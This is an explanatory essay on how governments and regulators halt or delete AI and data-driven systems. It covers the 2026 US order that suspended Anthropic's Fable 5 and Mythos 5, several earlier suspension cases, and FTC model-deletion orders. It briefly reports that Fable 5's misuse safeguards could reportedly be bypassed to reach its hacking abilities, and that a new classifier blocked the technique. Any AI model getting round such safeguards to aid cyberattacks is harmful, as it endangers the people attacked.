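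A bank that uses an AI system to assess borrowers will need to name an overseer who can halt the system. The bank must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank still has to decide what counts as a reason. If the overseer reports to a manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans, each doubtful case could turn into an argument about revenue. The bank could avoid some of those arguments by setting a limit beforehand, such as a maximum gap in approval rates between equally creditworthy men and women, and by having the overseer report to someone outside the lending business.

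## Government orders to suspend a service

If nobody inside a firm is willing to stop a system, a government can order the firm to stop it. A *suspension order* is an official demand that a firm stop offering a service or processing data, usually until it meets certain conditions. These orders directly test the argument that firms cannot stop the systems they earn from, because a firm that stops within hours of receiving an order could almost certainly have stopped the day before.

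A government order gives a firm more reason to suspend a service, because it adds penalties for continuing and provides an explanation that customers and shareholders are likely to accept. Quick compliance is therefore good evidence that the firm's controls work, but it gives little indication of whether the firm would have used them without an order.

### Anthropic withdraws its best models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic switched both off because of an order from the US government.

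Officials worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Their information came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

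The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a threat to national security.

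On either account, Anthropic let the 90-minute deadline pass with the models still running, then switched them off that night. It had the same engineers and controls at 2:30 p.m. as at 10 p.m., so it could have switched the models off in the afternoon but chose not to. By that night, the request had become a legal order backed by the threat of criminal and civil penalties. The technical work may have taken much less than the four and a half hours between the order and the shutdown, because Anthropic was still talking to officials that evening.

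Anthropic argued that the reported technique revealed only minor weaknesses, which other companies' models could also find, and that no developer could yet prevent every such bypass. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases by the leading AI companies. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

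Anthropic's critics thought it had brought the order on itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the fault or pausing access. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

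In terms of the stopping rule described earlier, Anthropic thought the alarm was much less likely to be real than the government did, but the order meant that the decision followed the government's estimate. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same weaknesses, which supports its view. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials had to decide before they had the results.

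### The control that was missing

The US order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States.

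According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could not tell which users the order covered, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic could also restrict access more selectively. According to Axios, it was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. It could also admit or block particular organisations. A few weeks earlier, it had quickly cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos at the government's request, a source told Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June, after the government gave its approval, it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. But it would have had difficulty telling a French engineer working in Ohio with an American bank card from an American customer.

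An order to suspend service to foreign nationals could cost a firm much more if it can't identify them, because it would have to suspend service to everyone. If foreign nationals provided 30% of a model's revenue, for example, the firm would lose all of the model's revenue instead of 30%.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). For a service with hundreds of millions of users, these checks could mean collecting a huge number of identity documents. They might also make suspension orders more common, since a government would face less resistance at home if its own citizens kept their access.

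Anthropic obeyed even though the order's legal basis was uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed the relevant powers for publicly accessible AI systems. A firm that is sure it would win in court may still comply first, because penalties can build up while it waits for a ruling.

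### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its best general model until that week. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), running sessions failed and new requests went to Opus 4.8. For many customers, the service therefore continued on an older model.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June, saying that the suspension had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to its platform.

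Legion had good reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms because it planned to ask the court for an emergency order, which courts normally grant only to prevent irreparable harm. Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so Legion must have run its business on something else before that week. Its better argument was that rivals would gain an advantage while it waited. A nationality check would have preserved access for Legion's American staff, but not for its Canadian developers working in Canada.

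The suspension also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. A British critic quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* complained that researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. This was a real loss, but studies, tests and pilots are easier to interrupt than work that people rely on. Users and developers had much longer to come to depend on GPT-4o before OpenAI first withdrew it.

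### What Anthropic lost

Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), twice as much as Opus, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Customers who moved the same work to Opus would therefore have paid Anthropic half as much for it, and those who moved it to a competitor would have paid Anthropic nothing.

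Anthropic's revenue gives a rough sense of scale. It earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Fable would have brought in a tenth of this:

| What Fable's customers do for 18 days | Anthropic's lost revenue | Share of the quarter's revenue |
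|---|---|---|
| Do the same work on Opus at half the price | About $115 million | 1% |
| Stop buying that work from Anthropic | About $230 million | 2% |

Access returned on 1 July, the first day of the third quarter, so almost all of the suspension fell in the second. Any lost sales would therefore have made third-quarter growth look better. Mowshowitz considered that growth disappointing. His suggested reasons included stronger competition, unpopular versions of Opus, and Fable's rules on retaining customers' data, but not the suspension.

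Herrera and Nolan called the export controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, disagreed. Its central forecast of Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 didn't change, because products such as the coding tool Claude Code ran on models the order didn't cover. But it cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered the bottom of its forecast range for the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion. It largely reversed these changes after the government lifted the order.

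On 26 October, Anthropic filed the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its share sale. Reuters had already seen the prospectus, and Business Standard published the Reuters report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus described the June suspension and warned that the government could take similar action again, which might damage the company's reputation. It also warned of possible "material revenue losses" from earlier events. In February, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

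Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, highlights another warning in the filing, that Anthropic's position on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list risks in IPO filings partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic lost much money in June.

The dispute with the Defense Department shows how a loss could last longer. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. A customer that has spent months moving its work to another supplier may not return when the original model becomes available again.

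### How Fable came back

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, and later on other companies' cloud platforms. Because the order had suspended access to the model rather than requiring its deletion, Anthropic did not have to rebuild anything.

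The service now had a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to check requests and responses. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. That model was an emergency fallback in June and is now a permanent fallback for individual requests.

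Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government took a similar approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Acting before wide release partly addresses Collingridge's problem of timing, because delaying a model is much less disruptive before anyone has built a product on it. But faults that appear only in wide use will still lead to arguments about withdrawing a running service.

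### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Cruise

OpenAI faced a similar order on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an immediate ban on processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. The Garante doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and objected that the service didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day and refunded Italians who had bought subscriptions in March.

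This order applied only in Italy, so OpenAI could comply by blocking Italian internet addresses and keep serving everyone else. People could evade the block by disguising their location, but it was far more precise than Anthropic's. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' age. OpenAI made these changes in four weeks without having to build a new model.

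DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, responded differently to privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea in early 2025. It told the Italian regulator, the Garante, that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could generally keep using it. In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the regulator and suspended new downloads in mid-February on its advice. Existing users could keep using the app, and DeepSeek made it available for download again in late April after changing its privacy policy.

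A ban on downloads stops a service from growing but hardly affects its current users, so it is a much weaker test of whether the firm can switch the service off. DeepSeek had also published its models for anyone to download, and neither regulator could recall those copies.

On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended, with immediate effect, Cruise's permits to operate taxis without a human driver. General Motors controlled the company. On 2 October, another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. After the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in California, and two days later in every other state.

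Cruise survived the loss of its main service because it depended far more on General Motors' money than on fares. The same halt would quickly have bankrupted a taxi company that relied on fares. The driverless taxi service never reopened, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. A firm that can easily stop a service may still be unable to restart it, particularly if it has lost the trust of regulators and investors.

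### The ban on Meta's behavioural advertising

Those orders all concerned new products, single countries or businesses that were losing money. In 2023, European regulators acted against *behavioural advertising*, which earns Meta nearly all its income. It selects adverts by tracking what people do, such as which posts they read and where they go. European law requires a legal basis for using personal data in this way. Meta had relied on its contract with users until Ireland's regulator rejected that argument. In April 2023, Meta switched to claiming a "legitimate interest".

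Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, considered this unlawful too. On 14 July, it banned Meta from behavioural advertising to Norwegian users on either basis for three months from 4 August, and later added a fine of one million kroner (about $100,000) for each day of non-compliance. The order still allowed adverts based on details that users had put in their own profiles, such as their age and town. Rather than switch to these, Meta went to court to block the order. It lost in September but kept running the behavioural adverts, so the fines continued.

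Meta's worldwide revenue that year was about $135 billion, so it earned $100,000 roughly every 23 seconds. Its Norwegian revenue is a fairer comparison. If Meta earned $1 million a day in Norway and would have lost 30% of it without targeting, the share in the earlier hypothetical, obeying the order would have cost $300,000 a day, three times the fine.

In late October, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, told Ireland's regulator to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. That increased Meta's possible penalty, because fines under European data protection law can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $5.4 billion for Meta. But the ban covered only the two legal bases that regulators had rejected, so Meta could continue if users consented.

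Meta therefore let users choose, from November 2023, between accepting behavioural advertising and paying for a version without adverts, which cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones. It also paused adverts to users under 18 in the region. For adults, Meta kept its advertising system running but changed the legal argument for it. The fee gave people a strong reason to consent, so Meta probably kept most of its income from targeting.

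The dispute then moved to the terms of that choice. In November 2024, Meta cut its prices and added a free option with less personalised adverts. In April 2025, the European Commission used a separate law on the power of large platforms to fine Meta €200 million for the earlier version. In December 2025, the Commission said Meta had agreed to offer EU users a clearer choice between fully personalised and less personalised adverts from January 2026. At that point, more than two years after the European ban, Meta was still showing behavioural adverts to users who consented.

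Meta's free option closely resembles the fallback that Norway's order allowed in 2023. Meta needed time to build it, as it did with the Dutch order on feeds without profiling, but it could evidently show adverts that relied on much less personal data.

### Stopping or negotiating

The cases differ in what the firm stood to lose, what disobedience would have cost it, and what it could offer instead:

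| Order | Income at stake | Pressure to obey | What the firm could still offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US, 2026 | Probably a small share | Criminal and civil penalties | Older models | Stopped that night |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | One country's users | Large possible fine | Service everywhere else | Stopped that day |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | New users of a free app | Regulator's advice during an inquiry | Service to existing users | Paused downloads |
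| Cruise, California, 2023 | Its main service, though it lived on its owner's money | Loss of its permits | Tests with safety drivers | Stopped at once |
| Meta, Norway and Europe, 2023 | The targeting behind most of its income there | $100,000 a day at first | Adverts with consent, or a subscription | Kept running and changed its legal basis |

The share of income at stake fits the pattern best. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek kept most of their business, and Cruise had an owner to pay its bills. Meta would have had to weaken its main source of income across a large region. But Meta also faced the smallest penalty relative to its size, so these cases can't show how much each factor mattered.

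A good substitute can encourage a firm either to obey an order or to keep the system in question. Customers could keep working with Opus 4.8, so obeying cost Anthropic less. Meta's substitute was a new legal basis, which let it keep the system that regulators had objected to. The wording of an order therefore matters as much as its severity. California told Cruise to take its driverless cars off the road, while European regulators barred Meta from using two legal justifications for its advertising, which allowed Meta to continue under a third.

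None of these governments ordered a firm, under threat of a severe penalty, to halt a system that supplied most of its income and had no lawful alternative. Meta might have stopped quickly under an order like that. A weaker order can still produce a real change if the daily fine exceeds what the firm would lose each day by using its best lawful substitute. In the Norwegian example, the fine would have had to exceed $300,000 a day.

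## Orders to delete models

Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is a legal remedy that requires a firm to destroy models it built or used unlawfully. The firm then has nothing to restore, whereas Anthropic could restore Fable 5 quickly because the government had only suspended it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered model deletion in 2019. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), by the law firm Weil, explains that earlier orders made firms delete unlawfully acquired data but let them keep the algorithms built from it. A trained model keeps working after its training data are deleted, so a firm could collect photos deceptively, train a model on them, delete the photos when caught and keep the model.

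A model can also keep causing harm after its training data is deleted. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 exact passages of training data from ChatGPT. Deleting the original files would not have prevented that.

### What a firm must destroy

Many FTC orders require the firm to destroy "affected work product", defined as any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" using the data in question. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because the firm must destroy the whole model if even one item in its training data is unlawful. It doesn't matter how much the item contributed or whether the firm knew about it.

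This is why he rejects the name "disgorgement". In law, disgorgement takes away only the profit a wrongdoer made from the wrong. Suppose a model is worth $500 million and unlawful data contributed 2% of its value. Disgorgement would cost the firm $10 million, while deletion would destroy the full $500 million. Disgorgement also usually transfers money to someone, whereas a deleted model is lost to everyone.

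Calling model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement" could threaten the remedy, because disgorgement means giving up past profits, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the law the FTC uses to seek injunctions does not let it recover them. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives the ruling because it restricts future conduct and involves no payment. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed his article for Jotwell, suggests that FTC commissioners may have been building a substitute for the financial penalties they were losing. That could explain why the orders became more common, but the first one came two years before the ruling.

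When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion and no statute specifically addressed it. Copyright law comes closest because it lets judges order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies.

### From Cambridge Analytica to Everalbum

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app that promised not to identify them. The FTC ordered the company to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company had shut down in 2018, before the FTC filed its complaint, so the order established the remedy but did not show whether a working business could withstand it.

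Everalbum was still in business. Its photo app, Ever, grouped pictures by the faces in them, and the company used some of those pictures to develop its own face recognition technology. It marketed the technology to other organisations, including police and military clients, according to Sorenson on a Harvard law journal's website. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about their control over face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts.

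The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum, which also traded as Paravision, 30 days to delete former users' photos and 90 days to delete any models developed with biometric data from users of its Ever app. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement and file a fuller compliance report a year after the order.

Everalbum had almost seven months to prepare, not just the 90 days after the final order. The settlement was public in January 2021, but the FTC didn't issue that order until 6 May, which put the deadline in early August. The order also let the company train new face recognition models on users' photos if they gave express consent. Wilf-Townsend notes that Everalbum had combined its users' data with public datasets, which gave it another possible starting point.

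The order included no fine, as LexBlog points out, so the main penalty was losing the data and models. The size of that loss depends on how good a replacement the company could build, and the order contains no figures on that.

The FTC used similar wording in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's information without proper parental consent. Orders against Edmodo and Ring followed in 2023. Edmodo, an online education company, had also used children's data without proper consent. Ring, a maker of home security cameras, had given employees and contractors wide access to customers' videos. Unlike Everalbum's order, Ring's excused the company from deleting a model if deletion was "technically infeasible".

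### Rite Aid and the models of other companies

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition systems from two suppliers to look for suspected shoplifters. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) describes some of the results the FTC alleged. Staff searched a child after a false match and stopped a Black woman whom the system had matched with someone described in the database as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC said Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy, train its staff properly or keep track of false alarms.

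In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for five years and to destroy its images of customers and any models derived from them. The law firm Mintz says this was the first time the FTC had used its power over unfair practices against allegedly discriminatory AI. Earlier deletion orders were based on how firms had gathered or kept data, whereas the FTC's main complaint against Rite Aid was about how it had used face recognition.

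Yet the order may not have covered the models that made the false matches. It applied to models derived from Rite Aid's images, so a supplier that had trained its model entirely on other images could keep it and sell it to another retailer.

Rite Aid also had to tell anyone who had received the images to delete them, along with any models derived from them. These recipients had not signed the settlement, and Lee says it is unclear what would happen if one refused, though the FTC might bring a separate case against it.

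In 2024, the FTC ordered the antivirus company Avast to delete models based on customers' browsing data and pay $16.5 million. Avast had sold the data after claiming that its products would block tracking. It also had to send deletion instructions to other companies.

### How firmly deletion binds

The FTC relies heavily on the firm's word that it has deleted a model. An investigator can check that a particular file is gone, but proving that nobody kept a copy is much harder. Everalbum's order let the FTC interview staff and demand records, and the threat of a perjury charge gave executives a reason to be honest. The order also allowed the company to keep a model if another law required it, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. Everalbum would have had to report this and delete the model once the obligation ended.

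If a firm uses a model's outputs to train another model before deleting the first, the second will retain some of what the first had learned. The words "in whole or in part" might cover the second model, but the connection could be traced only with good records. Other teams may also use a model's outputs without its owner's knowledge, which makes tracing even harder.

An order to delete a model is mostly ineffective once a company has published the model for anyone to download. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's language model Llama, which had millions of copies. A court could order Meta to delete its own copy, but the order would not normally bind others who had copies.

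LexBlog argues that large firms can absorb the loss of a model or two, and can collect new data and build replacements within days or weeks. That is plausible for a small, specialised model but much less so for a leading language model. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Achille, Kearns and colleagues likewise write in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) that retraining a large model from scratch is not a trivial remedy for bad data. They worked for Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in cheaper remedies, but the high cost of training is not in dispute.

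The deadline can matter as much as the cost of training. Suppose a model earns $1 million a day, and a lawful replacement would take 60 days and $10 million to train. A firm that must delete the model immediately and has no fallback loses $70 million. With 90 days' notice, it can train the replacement first and lose only the $10 million. If the replacement earns 10% less because it was trained only on lawful data, the firm also loses $36.5 million a year. A firm with plenty of computing power could therefore lose more money from giving up the data than from giving up the model.

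### When deletion fits the wrong

Supporters of deletion want it to be a severe penalty. In *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters (2022) argue that the threat of deletion makes companies track where their data come from, and they accept that an order could in effect shut some companies down.

Wilf-Townsend worries that deletion orders could be too harsh on companies that have done little harm. Shakespeare's complete works are about 1.2 million tokens, or roughly 0.000009% of the 13 trillion reportedly used to train GPT-4. If using those works had been unlawful, an order with the FTC's usual wording would still have required deleting the entire model.

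Such a rule would also give people with small claims enormous bargaining power. A blogger might lose $10,000 when a developer trains a model worth $1 billion on her posts. If she has a 1% chance of winning an order to delete the model, the developer could rationally pay her up to $10 million, a thousand times her loss, to drop the case.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts deciding whether to order a model's deletion start with a rough estimate of how much of its value came from unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. Otherwise the court should consider whether the firm knowingly broke the law, whether keeping the model would do more harm than destroying it, and whether a narrower remedy would work. He compares this to cases where a building accidentally extends slightly onto a neighbour's land, in which courts often make the builder pay for the land instead of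 ordering the building's demolition.

Kaminski objects that estimating how much each dataset contributed would bring back the valuation problems that make deletion attractive. But a rough estimate would often be enough. One novel clearly contributed little to GPT-4, for example, while Cambridge Analytica's targeting tools clearly depended heavily on Facebook data. The difficult cases are those in between, such as a general model that a firm has adapted with a small but valuable set of unlawful data.

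Lee separates two remedies that are both called algorithmic disgorgement. One destroys a model because of the data that went into it, and the other because its use harms people. She compares the second to a product recall, which can begin with a warning label or a repair and only later require a company to stop selling the product. A harmful model might need a new safeguard rather than destruction. As Jotwell summarises her argument, deletion can also fail to affect the company at fault and hurt innocent businesses that have built on the same model. She would reserve deletion for egregious wrongs or very serious potential harm.

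One proposed substitute is *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Wilf-Townsend reports that current methods remove information imperfectly and can make the model perform worse. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that unlearning cannot undo past unlawful copying. Deletion can't undo it either, so this is a better argument for paying damages than for choosing deletion over unlearning.

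### Has a firm had to delete its main source of income?

None of these orders clearly required a working firm to delete a model that earned most of its income:

| Order | Firm's main business | Did the models earn most of its income? |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Targeted political and commercial advertising | Perhaps, but the firm had already closed |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photo app and face recognition | Possibly |
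| WW, 2022 | Weight-loss programmes | Very unlikely |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Online education | Probably not |
| Ring, 2023 | Home security cameras | Very unlikely |
| Rite Aid, announced 2023 | Pharmacies | No |
| Avast, 2024 | Antivirus software | Probably not |

Everalbum is the closest case, but it had months to prepare and could train new models. The FTC has used similar wording in orders against companies that sold location data, including X-Mode in 2024 and Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla in January 2025. Those orders may have affected a more central part of each business, but it is unclear how much of the companies' income came from models rather than from the data.

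All the FTC orders in the table were settlements except the one against Cambridge Analytica, which was unopposed. A firm that would lose most of its income by settling has a strong reason to fight instead, so the settlements probably involve mostly models that firms could do without.

The largest companies have generally kept their models. In 2019, the FTC fined Google over children's data on YouTube. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, objected that the fine did nothing about the extra value the data had given YouTube's algorithm. Facebook kept its face recognition technology after a settlement with the FTC that year. Both cases came before the FTC's first deletion order. In 2023, after that order, the FTC limited how Amazon could use children's Alexa recordings in future but did not make it delete models already trained on them. Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy face recognition models,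 then settled without that condition.

Regulators elsewhere have begun to use the remedy or claim the power to use it. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that Alipay had received data on about 40 million KakaoPay users without their proper consent. It ordered Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which users might lack funds. The model was one scoring tool in a huge payments business, so losing it would hardly have threatened Alipay's income. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that they could, in some circumstances, order the erasure of an unlawfully developed model.

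Copyright suits could go much further. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of all of OpenAI's language models that incorporate Times articles. If the court agreed and the order covered OpenAI's current models, the company would have to destroy the basis of most of its business. A proposed settlement between authors and Anthropic also includes a deletion requirement, but IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* says that destroying models may not be at issue.

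The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and OpenAI has since retired even GPT-4o, which it released after the suit began, from ChatGPT. An order to delete only the models of 2023 might therefore do OpenAI little harm. An order that also covered their successors could threaten the company, unless the court gave it time to train replacements without the Times's articles.
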